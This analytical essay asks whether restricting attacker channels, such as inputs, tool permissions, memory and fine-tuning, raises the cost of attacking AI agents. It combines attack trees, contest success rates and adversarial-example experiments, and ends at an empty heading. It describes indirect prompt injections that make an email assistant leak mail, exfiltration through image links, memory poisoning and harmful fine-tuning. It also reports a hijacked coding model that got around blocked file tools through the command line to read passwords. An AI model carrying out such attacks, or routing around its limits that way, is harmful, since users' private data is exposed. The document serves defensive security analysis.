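# Whether limiting where an adversary may act raises the cost of attacking AI systems

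## What is being limited, and how the cost of an attack is measured

Developers protect AI systems from outside attackers in two broad ways. They can train the model to behave properly even when it reads malicious input, or they can restrict where an attacker can act: which text reaches the model, which tools it can call, who can edit its stored notes, and which internal parameters a customer can retrain. A channel is any place where an attacker can put something into an AI system or get something out of it, and a limit is a defense that closes or narrows a channel. The attack surface is the set of channels open to a given attacker. Limits appeal to engineers because many of them work even when the model fails to detect malicious input. Whether they raise the cost of an attack is less obvious, since an attacker may switch to another channel when one is closed.

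### Four things to limit in an email assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide for AI agents (systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions itself), describes an email assistant that reads incoming mail from anyone, searches the owner's private inbox and sends replies. An attacker only has to email the owner. A spam message could contain text telling the assistant to collect private messages and send them to an outside address. If the model complies, the attacker gets the owner's mail. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination that makes this possible: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta advises developers to give an agent at most two of these in one session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it.

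The most direct fix is to limit the input channels. If the developer lets the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, the spammer's text never reaches the model. But email is only one of several inputs. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a security layer for agents, lists web pages, local files, the descriptions that outside suppliers attach to their tools, and "skill" files, which are packages of reusable instructions that users download.

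Tool permissions govern what the model can look up and do. The assistant might have no access to the private inbox, so an attacker who hijacked it would have no private mail to steal. Or it might be allowed to send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

Editable context is material that the system stores and later feeds back to the model, such as memory notes and retrieved documents. It is a delayed input channel, because an instruction from an email that gets saved in the assistant's memory can still reach the model after the email is gone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) includes "context and memory poisoning" among the attacks companies should test for, because the influence can persist across tasks and even across users. A limit here might bar the system from saving text from incoming email as notes.

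Some adversaries can also change a model's trainable weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. A spammer has no access to them, but a customer can change them if the provider sells fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. The provider can limit these changes by freezing some of the weights or restricting which examples it accepts.

### The attacks

The spam message is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads so that the agent will act for the attacker. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls this "agent hijacking". The attack does not require much skill. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model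 to approve it.

Exfiltration means sending private data from a system to the attacker. The obvious example is forwarding the inbox to an outside address, but Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can also do this, including one that only loads an image.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse, as when someone puts a request for malware inside a story and the model writes the malware. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack contests, stresses that in an indirect injection the user does nothing wrong. This difference affects which limits are practical, because a developer can keep strangers' mail away from the model but can hardly block the user's own messages.

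Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes a safety-trained model's refusals. A customer uploads examples of an assistant answering dangerous requests, and the retrained model then answers such requests too.

Any of these attackers may be adaptive, meaning that they know the defense and design the attack against it. For instance, a spammer who learns that the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders might persuade one of the owner's colleagues to forward the spam.

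### Limits in code and limits in behavior

An allow-list is a list of the only destinations, tools or values that a system permits, and ordinary code enforces it. In ClawGuard, which Zhao and colleagues describe, a program checks each tool call before it runs, comparing its command, file path or network destination with a list of forbidden patterns and a list of permitted ones. A forbidden match blocks the call, even if a permitted pattern also matches. If neither list matches, the user decides. When a call has several parts, the strictest verdict on any part applies to the whole call. Even if an attacker has completely fooled the model, the program returns the same verdict on the same call. Freezing a weight works similarly, because the training program does not change that weight, whatever examples the customer uploads.

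By contrast, telling the assistant in its standing instructions to ignore any commands it finds in emails does not close off any route of attack. The text still arrives, and the defense depends on what the model does with it. David C explains that this is unreliable because a language model receives one stream of tokens (the word fragments it processes) and predicts the next one, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. OpenAI says, "Instructions alone are a weak defense." Training helps more than instructions do. Willison (2026), a long-standing skeptic, wrote in June that the labs' training against injection does appear to make these attacks much harder, though he still advised against relying on it where the damage would be irreversible.

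Many real defenses combine limits enforced by code with judgments made by a model or a person. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an "auto mode" in which a classifier, itself a trained model, judges whether a tool call looks dangerous, and the software blocks the calls it flags. Because a model decides what the code blocks, an attacker can try to fool the model. ClawGuard has a similar weakness, since a language model inspects each new skill file before the user confirms it. Human approval fails when people click through warnings without reading them.

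Code alone does not guarantee much either. A filter that rejects known malicious phrases is ordinary code, but David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can rephrase endlessly. An allow-list is stronger because it blocks everything its author did not list, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Its weakness is that an entry may permit more than the author realized.

### What a success costs

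The cost of an attack is what a success requires in attempts, queries to the model, money, expert hours, training examples or exposure to detection. In a simple model, an attacker spends F on developing an attack, and each attempt then costs c and succeeds independently with probability p. A success takes 1/p attempts on average, so its expected cost is F + c/p. If the same attack works on N targets, the development cost per success falls to F/N. N can be large for prompt injection. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

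The risk of detection is harder to put into a formula. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, which gives a defender who logs failed tool calls a chance to spot them early. A limit that doubles the number of attempts may therefore more than double the risk of getting caught, or it may not change that risk at all if nobody reads the logs.

Testers mostly report p as an attack success rate, but they don't all define that rate the same way. It can be counted per attempt or per scenario, and the choice affects how secure a model appears. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust, with attackers succeeding in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. They succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5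 Pro, so they needed roughly seventeen times as many attempts per success against Opus 4.5. But attackers broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, so its low success rate per attempt does not mean it was secure in every scenario.

Success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, lies between these two ways of counting. If attempts were independent, it would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. The formula would predict about 38% within ten and over 99% within a hundred. The most likely reason for the gap is that p differs between targets. Attackers get through the weak ones early, and further attempts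 are spent on targets where p is tiny or zero. Success rates at several values of k therefore tell us more than a single rate. A rate that keeps climbing with more attempts suggests that the defense only delays attackers, while one that levels off suggests that some goals are out of reach of these particular attacks.

| What the testers counted, for Claude Opus 4.5 | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
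| Contest attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Contest scenarios broken at least once | 35% (13 of 37) | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Strong attacks, within 10 attempts | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Strong attacks, within 100 attempts | 63% | The Decoder |

All five numbers are for the same model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often compare success rates that are not comparable. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They ask testers to state what counts as success, which goals the attacks pursue, and what resources and information the attacker has. They also ask whether the test measures success accurately.

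The reported success rate depends heavily on which attempts are counted and what qualifies as a success. Dziemian and colleagues divide 8,648 successes by all 271,588 attempts, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by only the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging would have given 12.8%. They also usually required the attack to leave no trace in the agent's final reply, so an attack that did the damage but was visible in the reply generally counted as a failure.

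### Why a low success rate can mislead

Many defenses have done very well in tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr and thirteen co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, criticizes the usual test, in which researchers run a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated search not designed for the defense. A defense can keep the attack success rate near zero on such a test because it blocks those particular strings. The test therefore measures p for an old attack. An adaptive attacker spends F again to develop a new attack with a higher p, and the cost per success may end up only a little higher than before, especially if the new attack works on many targets.

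Anthropic reports a case where the attack success rate rose after the attacker received more training. Gray Swan built an automated attacker called Shade, trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, and ran it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same scenarios, that version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5. Some of the Opus 5 traffic in the earlier test went to an older fallback model, which makes the comparison less reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in that test, and the success rate against it still rose from 0.3% to 19.47%.

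A tester who had seen only the first set of numbers would have badly overestimated both models. The second set underestimates them, because both versions of Shade trained on the scenarios they attacked. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk being detected with each attempt. The rates also leave out F, the cost of training the better attacker. An attack with a 90.93% success rate could be cheap or fairly expensive, depending on who pays for the training and how often they can reuse the trained attacker.

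Willison cautioned that 6,000 failed injection attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. If the attempts were independent, the success rate is below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like those people tried.

### What a limit can achieve

A limit can make an attacker's goal impossible. If the email assistant cannot send data outside, no wording of the spam message will exfiltrate the inbox. Attacks with other goals may still work. In one of the contest scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the injected text makes the assistant mark an urgent deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. The owner misses the deadline, and the attack needs no outgoing channel except the summary.

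A limit that doesn't prevent an attack can still make it harder to carry out or easier to notice. With a trusted-senders rule, the attacker has to compromise or deceive someone the owner trusts, which takes more work and involves another person who might raise the alarm. Detection software can have this effect without closing a channel. When Anthropic switched on probes that scan incoming material for injected instructions, the stronger Shade attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, though it still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. On average, the attacker needed about five times as many attempts per success, which matters little unless attempts are expensive or conspicuous.

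The attacker may instead reroute, reaching the same goal through another channel at about the same cost. Suppose the developer restricts outgoing mail to an allow-list of recipients but still lets the assistant load images from any web address. The attacker can then get the data out through image requests. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that drafts replies to customers, noting that requiring approval before it sends a message does not prevent disclosure "through another permitted path". The cost of an attack depends on the least costly route left open, so the same allow-list may raise it a great deal in one system and hardly at all in another.

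Several kinds of evidence help show which of these results a limit produces. Theory can establish when closing a route must raise the cost of an attack, given assumptions about the alternatives. Controlled experiments can narrow one channel while holding the others fixed. This gives a clean estimate of how much that channel helps an attacker, but it shows rerouting only if the experimenter leaves a second channel open. Designers of systems with enforceable rules can sometimes prove that an attack is impossible, but only for the goals the rules cover. Red-team contests, in which people compete to break a system, test it against human ingenuity, though contestants usually have more information than a real attacker would. Case reports from products cover whole systems, including forgotten channels, but only describe attacks that someone noticed and chose to publish.

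## Theory: when closing one route makes an attack dearer

An attack tree is a diagram for working out which route to a goal costs an attacker least. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described the method in *Attack Trees* (1999). The attacker's goal is at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below, down to single actions. Some branches are alternatives, such as picking a safe's lock or cutting the safe open. Others are steps that are all required. To overhear the combination, for example, a thief has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it aloud. Once each action has a price, an analyst can work up the tree to find the cost of the goal. A set of alternatives costs as much as the cheapest one, because the attacker can choose, while a set of required steps costs the sum of all of them.

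Schneier's safe also shows why a countermeasure can achieve less than its designer hoped. For a thief without special equipment, the cheapest attack is to bribe someone who knows the combination, at $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes threatening the person, at $60,000. The countermeasure adds $60,000 to the cost of a bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe.

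### A worked example

Consider an AI agent that browses the web, uses tools from outside suppliers, keeps a memory and has access to private data. An attacker who wants the data needs a way in for the malicious instruction and a way out for the data. In arbitrary units, it costs 10 to get the instruction in through a web page, 40 through a tool description and 200 through the agent's memory. Getting the data out costs 5 through a link and 30 through an email. The cheapest attack therefore costs

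min(10, 40, 200) + min(5, 30) = 10 + 5 = 15.

| What the developer closes | Cheapest attack left | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Web page, then link | 15 |
| Tool descriptions | Web page, then link | 15 |
| Links | Web page, then email | 40 |
| Web pages | Tool description, then link | 45 |
| Web pages and links | Tool description, then email | 70 |
| Web pages and tool descriptions | Memory, then link | 205 |
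| Links and email | None | Out of reach |

Closing tool descriptions while web pages are still open does not raise the cost of an attack, because the attacker was not going to use them. Once web pages are closed, closing tool descriptions as well raises the cost from 45 to 205. A developer who tested each limit separately would conclude that closing tool descriptions has no effect.

Suppose the cheapest route for some step of an attack costs a, the next cheapest costs b, and everything else the attack requires costs R. The attack then costs a + R. Closing the cheapest route raises the cost by b − a, to b + R, which is a large rise only if b is much larger than a. Closing any other route alone leaves the cost at a + R. If every attack needs the step and the developer closes all the routes for it, the adversary can't reach the goal at any cost.

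Many limits narrow a route without closing it. If a limit adds d to the cheapest route, the cost of the attack rises by d or by b − a, whichever is smaller, as happened with the bribe. If the limit adds d to every route for a required step, the cost rises by the full d. In the example, a check that adds 50 to links alone raises the total from 15 to 40, since the attacker switches to email. The same check on both exits raises it to 65.

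How much a rise in cost matters depends on the attacker's other costs. Closing web pages triples the cost of the cheapest attack, from 15 to 45. If every route also required 1,000 units of development work, the total would rise from 1,015 to 1,045, or 3%. The effect also depends on how much the attacker values the data. An attacker who values it at 100 will still pay 45, but not 205. Costs also differ between attackers, which is why Schneier insists on combining the tree with knowledge of who is attacking. Someone who already maintains a popular tool might be able to alter its description for 2 units. That person's cheapest attack would cost 7, whether or not web pages were closed.

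### Why a smaller attack surface is not a higher cost

Software engineers have long had another way to score this kind of exposure. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, list the places where data enters or leaves a program, the connections an outsider can open to it, and the stored data that both the outsider and the program can reach. They give each item a ratio of potential damage to the attacker's effort. A function that runs with full administrator rights scores high on damage, and one that only an authenticated user can call scores high on effort. They then add up the ratios for each of the three kinds of item.

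Some evidence supports this idea. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) describes an earlier, rougher comparison of the attack surfaces of seven versions of Windows, in which Windows Server 2003 had the smallest. This was consistent with how the versions had fared against worms such as Code Red and Nimda.

But the metric is a sum, while the cost of an attack is the cost of the cheapest open route. *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System*, by Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, proves that a larger surface gives the same attacker more potential attacks. The example agent has six, since each of its three entries can be paired with either of two exits. Closing either web pages or tool descriptions leaves four, so both limits shrink the surface equally by that count, but one triples the cost of an attack and the other leaves it unchanged.

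Weighting each entry by its ratio of damage to effort helps, though not enough. If the three entries allow equal damage and the costs above measure effort, the ratios are 1/10, 1/40 and 1/200, which add up to 0.13. Closing web pages removes 77% of that total, so the metric correctly ranks it first. But closing tool descriptions still removes 19%, even though the cheapest attack costs the same as before.

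Manadhata and Wing intend the metric for comparing versions of one system, or systems that do the same job. They don't claim that it measures the cost of the cheapest attack, and they note that a large surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. They argue for a smaller surface because developers will always ship software with undiscovered flaws. This is a good reason to close tool descriptions even while web pages stay open. If someone discovers next month how to plant a malicious description for 3 units, a developer who has already closed that route will be unaffected.

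### What breaks the conditions

The arithmetic assumes that each step takes separate work. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) give a small counterexample in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*. An attack has two required steps. Action a (cost 3) or action b (cost 2) completes one, and b or c (cost 4) completes the other. Adding the cheapest option for each step gives 2 + 2 = 4, but the true cost is 2, because the attacker can complete both steps by doing b once. This error always makes the system look safer than it is, because the sum counts the same work twice. It's also hard to avoid in a large system, because the calculation has to track which actions each attack uses. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when steps can share actions, so no known method stays fast in the worst case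 as the diagram grows.

An outside tool can serve as b. Its supplier writes the description that the model reads and, if the tool runs on the supplier's server, also receives whatever the model sends when it calls the tool. In the worked example, an attacker who supplies such a tool pays 40 and can get the data out without a link or an email, so a developer who had blocked both would wrongly think the data was safe.

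Alternative routes can also share a weakness. The same model reads them all, so wording that works on a web page may well work in a tool description. Suppose that finding the right wording accounts for 8 of the 10 units on the web route and 8 of the 40 on the tool route. An attacker who found the wording before losing the web route needs only another 32 units to use the tool route. If finding the wording accounted for most of the 40, the attacker would need very few more.

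A second problem is that the diagram contains only the routes someone thought of. Schneier suggests asking other people to add to it, over several months if necessary, and concedes that it may still miss an attack. If an attacker can find and use an unlisted way in for 20 units, closing web pages raises the total to 25 instead of 45, and closing every other listed entry as well leaves it at 25.

With AI agents, the attacker may not have to search for another route, because the model may find one. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a collection on his blog, Willison describes a test by the security firm PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to a file that contained passwords. After trying them, the hijacked model found that it could read the file through the command line. The attacker's text had asked for the passwords but had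 not supplied this route. More capable models will probably be better at finding such routes, so a limit that leaves an equivalent tool available may add very little to the attacker's effort.

Exceptions made for convenience do the most damage when a limit was meant to close a required step completely. If the developer closes links and email but permits one outside address that an attacker can exploit for 12 units, the attack costs 22 units. Claude's web-fetching tool had such an exception. Ordinary code prevented the model from opening addresses it had composed itself, so it could not put private data in an address. But the tool would follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison reports that Ayush Paul built a site where the model's choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

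Defenders also have to guess which attacks are cheapest. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who knows what each defense costs but is unsure what each attack costs. The attacker knows the cost of each attack and in every round exploits the cheapest open route, if it is profitable. In the paper's simulation, with 25 possible threats and moderate uncertainty, a defender who can invest only once buys 12 defenses and suffers an attack in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who can add defenses later starts with 9 and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earns a better return on the investment, 52.8% against 31.2%. At high uncertainty, the defender who can invest only once buys no defenses.

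On this account, an attack through a new route does not prove that the earlier limit was a mistake. It may be sensible to wait and let attackers reveal the weak points. However, the simulation assumes that an attack causes a loss of only $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million. Waiting is a poor plan when the first successful attack would leak something irreplaceable.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

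Willison's lethal trifecta is the argument that an attacker can steal data through an AI system only if the system reads untrusted content, has access to private data and has a way to send data out. Removing any one of these makes the theft impossible, however easy the other two are to exploit. Much of the argument's appeal is that a developer can apply it without estimating how much effort an attack takes. Willison calls removing one of the three the only reliable protection, and generally recommends restricting the way out because that takes the least away from the product. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, does this by restricting outgoing network requests, but malicious text can still reach the model and distort its answers.

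The three ingredients can come from different places. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) applies the idea to the skill files that users download for their agents. It pools the capabilities of all an agent's skills and checks them against ten forbidden combinations. A skill that reads files and a skill that sends data over the network may each be harmless, but together they match the pattern for data theft. The check covers only two of the ingredients, access to data and a way to send it out, because exposure to an attacker's text depends on how people use the skills.

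Meta's Agents Rule of Two has the same structure but covers more attacks, because its third property is the ability to change state (for example, by making a payment) or communicate externally. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition because his own version dealt only with stolen data. He judged the rule the best practical advice available while defenses against injection remained unreliable. Both he and Meta acknowledge a 2019 rule for Google's Chromium browser, under which programmers should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

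Meta describes several designs. A travel assistant reads the open web and holds the user's personal details, so it has to ask before it books or pays, and it can open only addresses that trusted sources returned. A research assistant can browse and fill in forms anywhere, but it runs in an isolated browser with none of the user's logins. An internal coding agent can change production systems, so Meta filters the agent's inputs by author. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session, for example by searching the web and then permanently losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It may have read a malicious instruction by then, but it can't send anything out.

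The guarantee covers only attacks that need all three properties, and Meta acknowledges that it does not cover false information in the agent's answers. Memory creates a less obvious gap because Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session. If an agent saves a stranger's text in one session and reads it in another, where it has private data and a way to communicate, the attack has all three properties. Developers can avoid this by treating that text as untrusted input whenever the agent reads it.

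A more basic objection is that developers can rarely remove any of the three completely. Access to private data is often the reason for having the assistant. When the makers of the coding tool Cursor advised users to connect only to trusted content, Willison replied that this was difficult because attackers have so many ways to slip text in. He also describes the possible ways to send data out as "almost limitless". Meta's fallback, human approval, also looks weak. Willison cites an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their routine permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it.

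The reply is that removing one is enough, and the developer can choose which. An allow-list of routes for sending data out doesn't depend on a human reviewer staying alert, and some systems go further by tracking where each piece of data came from. Even an incomplete limit can make an attack harder if it blocks the easy routes and leaves only awkward ones. This argument is convincing for a product whose developer controls every route, but much less so for someone who connects tools from several suppliers, because nobody has a complete list of the routes. Willison himself says that vendors cannot protect those users.

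### Evidence from crime prevention

Criminologists call rerouting displacement and have studied it for decades. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit, and concluded that displacement is the exception and usually smaller than the gain. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, they found displacement in 26% of the checks for it, while in 27% crime also fell in places or ways that the measure had not targeted. Only 49 of the 572 checks looked for a change of method, the closest match to switching channels, and 22% of those found it. The Center warns in *Appendix A* to the same guide that many of the studies had weak designs. The comparison with software attackers is also loose. Many offenders are opportunists who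 stick to places and methods they know, the Center explains, and even determined ones need time to learn new ones. Someone attacking an AI system can try another channel without traveling, and can copy a method that somebody else worked out. Payment fraud is probably a better guide. Böhme and Moore recount that when UK banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals switched faster than the banks had foreseen, taking cloned cards to foreign cash machines and making more fraudulent purchases without a card present.

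## Experiments on how much of an input the attacker may change

The attack-tree example used made-up costs. For image classifiers, researchers have measured how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker is allowed to change less of the input, and a short formula predicts the result.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Typically, the attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see, and the classifier's answer changes. Researchers cap the change with a perturbation budget, because an attacker with no cap could swap in a different photograph. They measure the change with a norm. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th number in the input, the p-norm is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). With p = 1 this is the total size of the changes, and with p = 2 it is straight-line distance. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest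 change to any single number. A budget of e means the norm may not exceed e.

### A formula for closing part of the input

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who may change only k of the d numbers in an input. They found that an attack's strength grows with e(k/d)^(1/q), where e is the limit on the size of the change, measured in the p-norm, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. So q is 2 when p is 2, and 1 when p is infinite.

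The formula follows from the simplest possible classifier, which computes a score w·x + b and answers according to its sign. Suppose the score is m, a positive number. The attacker has to lower it by m, using only the open inputs. A change δ moves the score by Σwᵢδᵢ. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, implies that the most an attacker can achieve with budget e is

e × (Σ|wᵢ|^q)^(1/q), summed over the open inputs.

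The attack works if this is at least m. If the k open inputs are chosen at random, their sum of |wᵢ|^q is on average k/d of the sum over all d inputs. Taking the q-th root gives the factor (k/d)^(1/q), so the attacker needs a budget (d/k)^(1/q) times as large to make up for the closed inputs.

| Share of inputs left open | Budget needed, p = 2 | Budget needed, p = ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1× | 1× |
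| 50% | 1.4× | 2× |
| 10% | 3.2× | 10× |
| 1% | 10× | 100× |
| 0.1% | 32× | 1,000× |

The columns differ because the attacker can shift some of the budget from blocked pixels to the remaining ones when p = 2, but not when p = ∞, where each pixel has its own limit.

Suppose an attacker who can change a whole picture has to shift each of its 150,528 color values by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the attacker can change only a random 1% of the values, the formula gives a required shift of 100 steps each, which anyone would notice. At 0.1%, the required shift is 1,000 steps, more than the scale allows, so the limit makes the attack impossible, at least against a linear classifier.

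Real classifiers are not linear, so Godfrey and colleagues tested three neural networks: a small one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), a ResNet9 for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a ResNet50 for larger ones (ImageNet). For each image, they let the attack change only a new random set of pixel values. They then used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts those values to increase the model's error and trims the change to fit the budget. With p = 2 and p = ∞, the curves of success rate against budget were far apart for different values of k. After the researchers rescaled the budget by (k/d)^(1/q), the curves almost coincided on all three datasets, which is strong evidence for the fit, although it is only visual.

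Success fell markedly only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the input. This is consistent with the formula. Putting 90% of the pixels off limits multiplies the required budget by 3 or 10, so an attacker whose budget already exceeds the new requirement can still succeed.

When p = 1, however, the attacker does best by using the whole budget on the input with the largest weight, so closing other inputs does not hinder the attack. The formula gives (k/d)^0 = 1, meaning that the limit has no effect. Godfrey and colleagues roughly correct this for the chance that the inputs with the largest weights are closed, assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution. With 100 of 10,000 inputs open, the correction implies that the attacker needs about 1.5 times the budget. On MNIST, it worked fairly well for the smallest values of k but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones.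 On the other two datasets, success sometimes fell as the budget grew, which suggests that the search itself was failing.

An attacker who can change only 1% of an input may therefore need 1.5, 10 or 100 times the budget, depending on what the budget restricts. Limiting where the attacker can act works best when they must keep every individual change small.

### When the attacker picks the open part

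Those experiments let the attacker change only randomly chosen pixels. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) studies attackers who choose which dimensions to change. Its analysis uses the classifier's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. A change helps the attacker only to the extent that it lines up with this direction. A random set of k dimensions typically captures a fraction √(k/d) of the gradient, which matches the formula for p = 2.

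An attacker can do far better than with random dimensions if the gradients for different inputs mostly point in a few shared directions. Suppose 10 directions capture 90% of the gradients' variation. One of the paper's theorems then guarantees that, for at least 87% of inputs, these directions capture at least half the gradient's length. In a linear model, an attacker limited to these directions would then need at most twice the full-access budget, compared with about 120 times for ten random dimensions of an ImageNet picture.

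Dohmatob and colleagues tested attacks limited to a single direction. They estimated the gradients of several networks from 1,000 examples, took the strongest direction, and used it to attack separate test data. For a network that told handwritten zeros from eights, the share of inputs that fooled it rose quickly with the budget, although the attacker used only one dimension out of 784. In a linear model, by contrast, changes at right angles to the gradient have no effect, however large they are.

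A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs shows how much the choice of inputs matters. Of these inputs, 100 have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0.1, and p = 2. In each case below, the attacker may change 100 inputs.

| Who picks the open 1% | Budget needed |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker, who takes the 100 heavy inputs | About 1× |
| Chance, if it leaves one heavy input open | About 10× |
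| The defender, who leaves only light inputs open | About 100× |

These limits are identical if we count only dimensions. But someone who sticks a patch on a road sign chooses where to put it, while an attacker who has taken over one of several sensors is stuck with that sensor, though it may be the one the model relies on most. A developer who reports that outsiders control only 1% of what a model sees has therefore said very little about security unless they also explain how that 1% came to be open. Defenders who want the 100-fold protection need to know which inputs matter to the model, and retraining the model could change which ones do.

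An earlier experiment, *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019), restricted attackers to changing meaningful features instead of pixels. The target classifier labeled faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. The attacker could alter a face only through an image generator with a few adjustable attributes. When the attacker could adjust only one attribute, accuracy fell to 52% for eyeglasses, 35% for age and 14% for nose shape. With three adjustable attributes, it fell to between 1% and 3%.

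Opening more attributes helped the attacker, but which attributes were open also made a big difference. The type of generator mattered too. With a different type, accuracy was still 70% with five attributes open, and fell to 39% when a sixth, eyebrows, was added. The one-attribute and three-attribute attacks used separately trained generators, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the number of attributes. Joshi and colleagues isolated that effect in a test on synthetic 100-pixel images, where accuracy fell as they opened more dimensions.

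### Why the formula does not carry over to text

The formula assumes a norm budget, which a text attacker usually doesn't have. An image attacker keeps changes small so that nobody notices them. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page can write anything that fits, and the reader has no original to compare it with. Text attackers often choose where to put the instruction as well. When they do, both assumptions behind the 100-fold figure fail, and these image experiments can't be used to estimate how hard it is to attack a language model with text. The closest equivalents to a norm budget are a length cap, a restriction on the permitted characters, or the need to look innocent to a human reader.

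Tests with long documents suggest that the attacker's share of the input matters little. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions hidden in papers, résumés, code changes and email threads of thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. A 70-token paragraph in a 10,000-token paper is 0.7% of the input. Yet with no defense in place, a plain instruction to give a high score worked on every synthetic paper that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reviewed. When the same model summarized email, a plain instruction worked only 21% of the time, but one that impersonated someone in authority worked 70% of the time.

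The researchers also tested MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injection. Attacks had succeeded against it close to 0% of the time on older benchmarks, whose inputs were typically tens to a few hundred tokens long. On the synthetic papers, an attack combining several known tricks succeeded every time. These are small open-weight models, and larger ones may do better. Still, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker controlled a smaller share of the input, the reverse of what one would expect from the image formula.

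### How much control a token gives

Researchers can recreate something closer to the image setting inside a language model. The model turns each token into activations, a list of numbers that its later layers process. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, let an attacker change these numbers directly for the first few tokens of a prompt. The goal was to force the model to continue with an exact string of randomly chosen tokens. The longest string the attacker could force half the time was

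t = κ × f × a / n.

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the fraction of each token's activation values the attacker may change, and n is the number of different prompts on which the same change has to work. The constant κ depends on the model, and was about 24 for a model with 70 million parameters and about 128 for one with 1.4 billion. An attacker who controlled one token's activations in the larger model could thus determine about 128 tokens of output, or about 16 if only a random eighth of the values could be changed.

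Fort put no cap on the size of the changes, so this law describes how much control a channel can carry without accounting for how large the changes must be. It still allows a direct comparison between changing activations and swapping input tokens. In the 70-million-parameter model, an attacker who could only swap input tokens had to choose about 8 of them to force each token of output. Per input token, an attacker with access to the activations could force about 200 times as much output. Accepting only text is therefore a substantial limit. A developer may weaken it unintentionally, because some systems feed images or retrieved documents into the model as activations, and an attacker could use that route instead.

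Separating the attack from the output gave little protection. Putting up to 100 tokens between them made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens between them, an attacker who changed one token's activations could still dictate about 8 tokens of output.

Attacking a chatbot may take fewer than 8 tokens, because that figure was measured with random strings as targets, which a model would almost never produce by itself. A real attacker usually wants something the model can already do, such as sending an email, and a short request in plain English may be enough.

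### Length as a price

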